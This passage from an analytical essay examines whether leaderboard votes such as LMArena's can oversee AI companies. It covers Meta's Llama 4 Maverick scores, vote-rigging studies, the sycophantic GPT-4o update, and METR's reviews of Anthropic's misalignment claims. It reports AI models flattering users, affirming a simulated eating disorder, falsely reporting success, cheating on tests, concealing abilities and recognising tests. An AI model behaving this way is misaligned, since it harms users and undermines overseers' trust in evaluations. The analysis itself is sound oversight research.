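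Repeated prompts could add to the advantage. Of the prompts Arena sent to Cohere's models in December 2024, 7.3% came back word for word in January, so a company with one month's prompts already has some of the next month's test. Arena strengthened its filters in July 2025 and now counts only a limited number of votes on the most common prompts, which removes around 10% of all votes. This reduces the reward for learning particular questions but doesn't stop a company from learning what voters like in an answer.

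### Llama 4 Maverick

The best-known case began in April 2025, when Meta released Llama 4 Maverick for anyone to download. Meta's announcement, quoted in Willison's *llama 4*, advertised an "experimental chat version" with a score of 1417 on the platform. That version ranked second, but people who downloaded Maverick got a different model.

The Decoder reported that the released version did much worse when Arena's voters judged it. Digital Watch's *Benchmark backlash hits Meta’s Maverick model* notes that it placed behind older competitors such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Style control had given little indication of this gap, since it moved the experimental version only from second to fifth, according to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests*. Much of what Meta had added was probably not length or formatting, and Arena's later adjustment for emojis and tone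 did lower the experimental version further.

The released model may have been stronger than its result on Arena suggests. Epoch AI's *Llama 4 Maverick* ranks it 15th of the 101 models Epoch was then tracking, on an index that combines many tests. The index and Arena's board cover different sets of models, so the two results can't be compared directly. Still, a buyer who relied on the votes would have overrated Maverick in the first week and perhaps underrated it afterwards.

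Arena responded by publishing more than 2,000 of the experimental version's battles so that people could read the answers. In the statement, which Willison (2025) reprinted, it complained that Meta should have made clear that this was "a customized model to optimize for human preference", and it promised to tighten its rules. Meta had some defence, since the rules did not specifically forbid customised versions and Meta had put the word "Experimental" in the model's name, though without saying that the result didn't apply to the free download (heise online, *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark*).

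Meta's conduct involved two of the three problems. It launched one model with another model's score, which a rule can forbid. It also tuned a model to please voters, and that tuning would have been equally effective if Meta had released the model.

### What Arena changed

Arena's rules are now stricter. Since 15 June 2025 it has kept a public list of retired models. Since September 2025, if voters tested a model anonymously before its release, Arena has marked the model's score as "preliminary" until enough new votes come in. This rule is broader than LMArena's original proposal, which would have applied only when a company had tested more than ten models in parallel. It is also vaguer, because the proposal required 2,000 new votes and the current policy requires only "enough".

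Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, its policy as of October 2026, also addresses the Maverick problem. A company that wants an early score must confirm in writing that the tested model is identical to the one it will release, release it within two weeks, and keep it available for at least 30 days. If the released model differs, Arena removes the model from the board until it has tested the released version. The policy has changed slightly since April 2026, when *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* still let a company choose the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before each conversation. The October version no longer mentions this option.

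New votes gradually remove the luck from a selected score. If 3,000 early votes have added 11 lucky points and remain in the calculation, another 3,000 votes will cut the error to 5.5 points, and 27,000 will cut it to about 1. Arena could remove the luck at once by discarding the early votes. It has done something similar at least once, in July 2026, when it recalculated Claude Fable 5's scores on four boards using only that month's votes. Arena didn't give a reason in its log.

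The current rules still let companies test several variants and choose among them. The policy doesn't limit the number of variants, and Arena shares the results with the companies privately. A company can withdraw an unreleased model in the middle of a test, but not a public one. The researchers had asked Arena to publish the scores of all variants and to set the same limit on variants for every company. Willison suggested that a footnote to each top score state how many variants the company had tried and how they had scored.

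Such a footnote would take little effort and help an overseer a good deal. If a company tried 27 variants and all scored within 15 points of each other, the published score fairly describes its work. If one variant scored 60 points above the rest, somebody should find out what was different about it. LMArena defends the present arrangement by arguing that only models the public can use should appear on the leaderboard. That is a good reason to leave unreleased models out of the ranking, but LMArena could publish their scores elsewhere.

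### False and careless votes

People who want a particular model to rise or fall in the ranking can cast false votes, regardless of how its company developed it. *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging* (2025) estimated how many votes this would take, using a copy of about 1.7 million past votes on 129 models to avoid affecting the real ranking. A few hundred new votes were enough to improve a model's rank.

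A few hundred votes can change the order at the top because the scores there are so close. If a model has won 5,000 of its 10,000 battles, winning another 200 raises its share of wins from 50% to 51%. That adds about 7 points to its score, more than three times the leader's margin over second place in September 2026.

The ranking is also sensitive to the loss of votes. Huang et al. changed the leader by removing 0.003% of votes, which would be about 50 in a set of 1.7 million. They picked those votes with hindsight, and removing 50 at random would hardly ever change the leader. The finding is best read as a measure of how thin the leader's advantage is. Neither it nor the simulations of false votes show that anyone has tampered with the ranking. *The Leaderboard Illusion* could not look for tampering because it didn't have Arena's raw data.

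Careless votes do less damage individually, because someone who votes without reading favours neither model on average. They mostly pull the scores together. If a tenth of the votes were coin flips, a model that deserved 54% would get 53.6%. But when scores are close, even a shift this small can change the order. Zhao, Rush and Goyal estimated that a model could move by up to five places if a tenth of the votes were careless or malicious.

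*Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* (2025) reports that its authors told Arena about a weakness in August 2024 and developed protections with Arena's team before publishing. Arena limits the number of votes from one internet address and uses tests to keep out bots. In July 2025 it improved its detection of prompts meant to reveal a model's identity, a change that affected less than 4% of votes. Two months later it began removing votes from users with statistically abnormal voting patterns, and in January 2026 it started applying its filters more consistently across all votes.

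These measures should make false voting slower and more expensive. Outsiders can't easily judge how well they work, because Arena doesn't publish all of its data and can't publish every detail of its filters without helping false voters evade them. *Improving Your Model Ranking* tested several defences and concluded that the platform still needed stronger ones, but it did so before Arena made most of its changes. Arena could hire a team every year to attack a private copy of the ranking, and publish how many votes the team needed to move a model by five places.

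### What better rules can and cannot cure

False votes and selective reporting both let something other than voters' honest preferences for the model on offer affect the score. Arena can therefore reduce them without changing what it measures. It can filter out false votes, discard votes cast before a release, publish the results of private tests and require that the tested model be the one people can use. These steps would be imperfect, but each would bring the score closer to what Arena intends it to be.

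Honest optimisation leaves the score accurate. A company could obey every rule, test a single model, and spend a year training it to write the answers Arena's visitors like. The model's score would rise because voters preferred it, and Arena would have no false votes to remove and nothing to disclose. The Decoder quotes the platform's view that if testing and data help models to suit millions of people's preferences, "that's a positive thing".

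Training a model on votes often improves it, for example by teaching it to answer the question directly or to stop refusing harmless requests. But voters also reward length, cheerfulness and false reports of success, and training favors whatever raises the score most easily. Wen and colleagues' experiment with Arena votes illustrates the risk, although the later criticism leaves the size of the effect in doubt.

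The accuracy a company gains by pursuing votes depends on how strongly popularity and accuracy are correlated among the versions it could build. If the correlation were 0.2, choosing the most popular of 27 versions would bring, on average, one-fifth of the accuracy gain from choosing the most accurate one. If the correlation were slightly negative, because the most popular versions sounded surer than they should, the choice would make the model less accurate. Arena found a weak positive correlation in its own comparison of released models. The correlation among one company's versions could be lower, since near-copies may differ mainly in style.

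Another possibility is to rank models by how much they are used by paying customers, who are harder to please than voters. Andrej Karpathy, a former OpenAI researcher, became suspicious of Arena when a Gemini model led it by a wide margin but disappointed him in use. In a comment that Willison reports, he suggested ranking models by their usage on OpenRouter, a service through which companies pay to use many different models. A customer who pays for a bad model loses money, and many customers run their own tests before they choose. But low prices also attract customers, and Willison notes that one very large customer could move the whole ranking by switching models. AI companies would also start to optimise for usage as soon as it brought them the same publicity as Arena.

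An overseer can at least find out when optimisation has made votes a poor guide to accuracy. To do this, they can give each new version of a model a second test that measures accuracy directly and that the companies can't see in advance. If a version gains 40 points on Arena but does no better on the private test, its maker has probably improved the writing. If it does worse on the private test, somebody should look at the answers voters preferred before the company makes the next version's answers more like them.

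## From a ranking to a decision

Finding that a popular new version of a model is less accurate makes no difference unless someone can delay or change that version. The last premise of the argument that votes provide oversight is that the results constrain which models companies train or release, which is true only if someone is obliged to act on a poor score.

### What follows from a score

Under the policy it published in April 2026, Arena releases a public model's score whatever the result, so a company can't suppress a poor one. Arena sends an unreleased model's results only to the company, which may then drop the model, change it or release it as it is.

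According to Arena's FAQ, a code-named model's score goes on the public board if the model passes the company's criteria for release and meets Arena's policy. The company's decision to release the model therefore affects whether the score is published, but doesn't depend on the score.

The only penalty in Arena's policy is removal from the leaderboard for breaking its rules on early scores and continued access. The policy sets no penalty for a low score.

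A low position can still hurt a company. Constantin reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google routinely cite Arena rankings when they launch models, and a company whose model lands in 20th place loses that publicity. But it can accept the loss and keep offering the model, as OpenAI did in November 2026 when GPT-6.2 Astra was below 15th on the text board. That was reasonable, since OpenAI's models cheated less than their rivals in Gray Swan's tests. A rule that forced low-ranked models off the market could have removed one of the better-behaved agents.

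Some regulators can compel a company to act. Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), a guide from a group that campaigns on AI risk, lists the European Commission's powers over general-purpose models such as GPT and Claude. The Commission can request information, demand access to a model or recall it, and these powers were due to start on 2 August 2026. Companies can show that they comply with the AI Act by following the voluntary Code of Practice or by other means. A sharp fall in a model's Arena score might lead the Commission to ask questions, but the Commission would have to justify a recall under the Act and couldn't do so just because people dislike the model.

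Neither Arena's policy nor OpenAI's published account of how it approves new versions makes release depend on an Arena score. A company or a large customer could write such a rule, but most such rules would work badly. A minimum score of 1,500 would mean nothing, because the zero point is arbitrary. A rule admitting the top ten models would always admit ten, however bad they were, and would exclude a good model as soon as ten better ones appeared. A more workable rule would compare a new version with the one it replaces and allow the release if users preferred the new one.

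### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

An update to GPT-4o shows how a rule like this can go wrong. OpenAI tested the update on ChatGPT users, and the tests relied on the same kind of evidence as Arena votes, including users' preferences between two answers.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company tested new versions of its model at the time. OpenAI ran each version on fixed sets of questions about mathematics, coding and conversation, and experts talked to it. Safety tests could block a launch, but they mostly dealt with malicious users, and OpenAI used its tests for deception and made-up facts mainly to track progress. Finally, a small number of users received the new version in an A/B test, which compares how people respond to two versions of a product. OpenAI looked at their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, their choices between pairs of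 answers and how much they used the model.

The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial. One added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the training reward. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

The model did well on the fixed questions, and the users in the A/B test seemed to like it, but some of the expert testers thought its behaviour felt "slightly off". They had not identified the problem as sycophancy, and OpenAI's launch checks did not test for it. OpenAI considered holding the update back based only on the testers' comments, but launched it because the users had responded well. It later called this the wrong decision.

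OpenAI began the release on Thursday 24 April and finished it the next day. ChatGPT had about 500 million weekly users at the time. The new version flattered people, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. Users complained publicly. *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, recounts a test in which a user pretended to have an eating disorder, asked ChatGPT for affirmations that celebrated hunger and dizziness, and received them. By Sunday, OpenAI had concluded that something was wrong, and that night it changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

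### Approval as a release criterion

The A/B test was a poor check partly because OpenAI had used the same kind of signal in training. If training on thumbs-up ratings makes a model more sycophantic, a test that counts thumbs-up ratings will record the change as an improvement. An independent check would have needed to measure something the training did not reward.

An invented example shows how little a favourable user test can reveal about this kind of fault. Suppose that 10% of updates have a serious problem with their behaviour. Users like 80% of the sound updates and 90% of the faulty ones, because the fault is pleasant. After a favourable test, the chance of a serious problem is

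(0.10 × 0.90) / (0.10 × 0.90 + 0.90 × 0.80) ≈ 11%

so the test has provided almost no information about the fault. Now suppose that expert testers express unease about half of the faulty updates and a tenth of the sound ones, whatever the users thought. Their unease would raise the chance from 11% to about 38%. That would be enough to justify a week's delay, even though the testers couldn't explain what was wrong and would more often than not be mistaken.

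OpenAI also wrote in its first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully considered how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. A person can give a flattering answer a thumbs-up and later regret the decision it encouraged, but the thumbs-up still counts. Arena's votes are at least as vulnerable to this problem.

Users also exposed the fault within days, through complaints that contained much more information than a vote. A published conversation lets other people judge what the model did for themselves, and one sufficiently bad example can justify an investigation. In an average of thousands of ratings, the same conversation would count as a single thumbs-down. The complaints were also effective because OpenAI could withdraw the update. In Sterz and colleagues' terms, the testers had some of the knowledge that oversight requires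 but lacked the power to act on it.

The case is limited evidence because OpenAI's two posts don't give the number of people in the A/B test or the size of their preference, and OpenAI described its explanation of the cause as an early assessment. The posts also don't show how Arena's voters would have judged the update. The case does show that a company can get favourable results from user tests, believe them, and release a model it has to withdraw four days later.

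OpenAI then promised to treat made-up facts, deception, unreliability and personality problems as reasons to block a launch, even when it can't measure them precisely and the A/B results look good. It added tests for sycophancy, gave more weight to hands-on testing and planned an early trial phase for users who volunteer to give direct feedback. Under these rules, users' approval can't override a serious concern about behaviour, although it can still support a launch. But these are OpenAI's own commitments, and OpenAI decides whether a concern is serious enough.

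### Who pays for the ranking

Arena's leaderboard could still put pressure on companies from outside if readers trusted it. That trust depends partly on Arena's independence, but Arena earns its money from the companies it ranks.

In September 2025 LMArena began selling a service called AI Evaluations. Its announcement, *New Product*, offers customers detailed evaluations based on visitors' feedback, samples of that feedback and agreed delivery times. Annualised revenue, which projects the current rate of sales over a full year, was $30 million by December and $100 million by June 2026. Arena's chief executive, Anastasios Angelopoulos, acknowledged that customers pay for what they use, so the revenue isn't recurring like income from subscriptions. An unhappy customer can presumably stop buying quite quickly.

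*LMArena*, Zhang's profile for the venture capital firm Contrary, names OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and Meta among the platform's primary customers. They use it for publicity and to choose between unreleased versions of their models. Angelopoulos said Arena competes "for the same dollar" as Scale AI, Surge and Mercor, companies that help developers refine their models. Arena therefore sells developers help with improving the models it ranks.

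Arena says its leaderboard and paid service use the same rules. When it launched the service, it promised to evaluate every model by the same method, whether or not the maker was a customer. It also promised to keep the public leaderboard free, reserve a sizeable share of its testing for public and open-source models, keep releasing important datasets, and offer flexible prices to non-profits. Outsiders can check part of this because Arena publishes its ranking code and a fraction of its data. In the announcement, Arena doesn't mention separate staff for the leaderboard and the paid service, a limit on how much revenue may come from one customer, or an outside inspector with access to all the data.

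Strangers cast the votes, but Arena decides how often each model appears, which votes to discard, when to retire a model and whether to adjust for style, and these choices affect the ranking. In 2024, adjusting for style moved one model 12 places. A conflict of interest could influence such choices even if nobody intends to favour a customer. For instance, staff might delay a correction that they expect several large customers to dislike.

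Arena's fact-checked ranking of July 2026 lowered models from several of its customers, who probably disliked the change. This is good evidence of Arena's independence, although Arena left the adjustment off by default. The paid service also cannot explain the unequal treatment that Singh and colleagues alleged, because they published their audit several months before the service existed.

### Auditors and rating agencies

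Assessors in other industries, such as company auditors, have long taken money from the organisations they assess. In 2000, the accounting firm Arthur Andersen earned about $25 million from auditing the energy company Enron and about $27 million from selling it other services. After Enron collapsed, the Sarbanes–Oxley Act of 2002 barred auditors of companies listed in the United States from selling most kinds of consulting to the companies they audit. It also created a public body to inspect audit firms. Arena resembles Arthur Andersen in one respect, since it publishes an assessment of a company's product and also sells that company advice on how to improve it.

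Credit rating agencies, which grade the risk that a borrower won't repay, get most of their fees from the borrowers. Before the 2008 financial crisis, they gave their highest grades to many mortgage investments that later failed. A seller could also ask several agencies for a preliminary opinion and hire the most generous one. Private testing on Arena creates a similar opportunity, except that the company chooses among versions of its model instead of among assessors. US regulators now require rating agencies to keep sales staff out of rating decisions.

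Arena has little formal power compared with auditors and credit rating agencies. Listed companies must have an audit, and regulators wrote credit ratings into rules about which investments banks and funds could hold, but nobody needs an Arena score to sell a model. As long as that is true, a distorted ranking can mislead buyers and investors but can't help an unsafe model meet a legal requirement. If hospitals or governments began to insist on an "Arena-tested" seal, the conflict of interest would matter much more, and Arena would need rules like those for auditors, starting with separate staff for its two businesses and an annual outside inspection.

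### France's compar:IA

A platform can avoid this conflict by having no customers. France's Ministry of Culture and interministerial digital directorate (DINUM) run compar:IA, a free public service that works much like Arena. It opened in October 2024 and by February 2026 had collected more than 600,000 prompts and 250,000 votes, mostly in French. Early on, it relied partly on free computing credits from suppliers including Google and Microsoft. It now pays for its own use of the models. Termignon, Zilinskas and colleagues (2026) describe this in *compar:IA* as a way to keep costs predictable and avoid depending on credits.

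The French government's stated purposes for the platform are to teach the public about AI models, including their biases and energy use, and to collect French-language data that anyone can study. It did not set the platform up to supervise AI companies. After each vote, the site estimates how much energy the answers took. Schools and universities use the site in lessons. In November 2025 the platform added a ranking, whose role Termignon and colleagues describe as exploratory and educational, "not a formal benchmark". They warn that comparing two answers may not capture safety, factual completeness and long-term usefulness.

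Removing the commercial interest doesn't change what people vote for. In *What Wins a Vote?*, Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent (2026), one of whom works for compar:IA, analysed about 137,000 of the platform's French votes. Between equally strong models, an answer with one standard deviation more bold text would win about 54% of the time after allowing for other formatting, and about 53% after also allowing for length and language. A more varied vocabulary had a slightly larger effect, at about 54%.

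Adjusting for formatting alone moved one version of Mistral Large, a French model, from 3rd to 24th. The full adjustment moved 36 of 116 models by at least ten places. But comparisons with outside tests did not show that the adjusted rankings measured ability better, so Zilinskas and colleagues recommend publishing both versions side by side. Before acting on the ranking, a public body would have to decide whether Mistral Large belonged in 3rd place or 24th, which it can't do from the votes.

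### Where votes are good evidence

Votes can still be useful to an overseer, mainly because of the range of questions behind them. When it launched its paid service, LMArena reported more than 250 million conversations and three million monthly users. Zhang reports that, as of December 2024, about three-quarters of each day's prompts were new. A team of testers would struggle to invent such a varied collection, and an overseer could search it for kinds of requests that their own tests leave out.

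Leaderboard prompts have gaps in their coverage of high-stakes uses. Termignon and colleagues think that people avoid entering confidential or work-related material on compar:IA because the platform may publish it. Law accounts for about 3.5% of its prompts and health for 3.2%. Even these may be mostly general questions, since a doctor is unlikely to paste in a patient's notes. Termignon and colleagues also suspect that people on such sites write short, artificial prompts to test the models, so even prompts from real users may not represent everyday use.

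#### Early notice of a decline

Votes can also reveal that a new version is worse in some way that users notice. The typical random error in a model's score is about 347/√n points after n votes, so the error in the difference between two versions with n votes each is about √2 times as large. For a drop of 20 points to be twice that error, each version needs

n = (2 × √2 × 347 / 20)² ≈ 2,400 votes

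If a board received 500,000 votes a month, spread evenly across 100 models, each model would take part in 10,000 battles. A 20-point drop would then be detectable in about a week, or sooner for new models, because Arena gives them extra battles. Few other sources of evidence are as quick and as broad.

This works only if Arena knows that the model has changed. If a company altered a model without telling anyone, the fit would mix votes on the old and new versions. OpenAI did not proactively announce the GPT-4o update, and admitted that its release notes had said too little about the changes. An overseer could look for unannounced changes by fitting each week's votes separately, but the votes would show only changes that people dislike. A model that suddenly refused to write in Portuguese would probably lose votes, but one that became more flattering might gain them.

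#### Refusals and matters of taste

Votes against refusals can help an overseer find requests that a model should have answered. The overseer could collect battles in which one model refused, the other answered, and the user preferred the answer. A reviewer would then judge which refusals were justified, because the votes alone don't show this.

On matters of taste, the user is often the best judge. If someone asks for a funny poem for a colleague's retirement and prefers the second of two versions, no expert can show that they are wrong. The same applies when users judge whether an email sounds too formal, or whether a French answer reads as if a French person wrote it. An organisation choosing a writing assistant should take such votes seriously.

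An average can still serve many people badly. If 60% of users like brisk answers and 40% like warm ones, a ranking would put the brisk model first for everybody. OpenAI concluded from the GPT-4o update that one default personality could not suit all of its users, and it planned to let them choose among several. Votes would be more informative about taste if platforms reported them by type of user, but compar:IA can't do this because it doesn't ask visitors about themselves.

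### Reviewing a stated safety claim

Whether a powerful model could cause a catastrophe is a question of fact, not taste, and few users would see any sign of the danger in a short conversation. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI risks, approaches the question by reviewing companies' arguments that their models are safe.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, gives METR specific claims to assess. Its section on misalignment, meaning a model's pursuit of aims that its developers did not intend, divides the case for safety into eight numbered claims. One is that the models are unlikely to have strong abilities that they conceal. Another is that they are very unlikely to have severe misalignment that affects their behaviour in general and that Anthropic does not know about. The section also lists ways Anthropic could be wrong, such as models recognising tests more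 often than it believes. A reviewer can accept one claim, reject another and ask for better evidence on a third. An Arena score of 1507 contains no claim about safety that a reviewer could check this way.

In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment was probably low as of July. But they attributed this mainly to the models' limited abilities, rather than to Anthropic's safeguards or training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. If the models are safe mainly because they can't yet do certain things, an overseer can no longer rely on the low-risk assessment once they can.

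METR's review was less independent than Arena's leaderboard in that Anthropic had the right to veto its publication or remove any part of it, whereas a company can't stop Arena from publishing a public model's score. Jurkovic and colleagues state that Anthropic removed nothing and that they changed none of their conclusions while Anthropic reviewed the draft. They describe their work as relatively lightweight because they relied entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the report.

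METR had more access for its next review. In November, its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) used extensive non-public data to assess the risk from AI that automates research. METR again agreed that the catastrophic risk was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. A disagreement about a threshold is easier to act on than a change in rank, because Anthropic defined the threshold in advance as a sign of danger.

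Neither METR nor Arena's voters can stop a release, but METR's criticism can lead a company to revise its case. METR found that Anthropic's February report on automated research did not adequately support its conclusion, and METR (2026) then expected Anthropic to change the public version. Anthropic or a regulator would still have to decide whether the remaining doubts justified holding a model back, but they would know which claim was in doubt and what evidence was missing.
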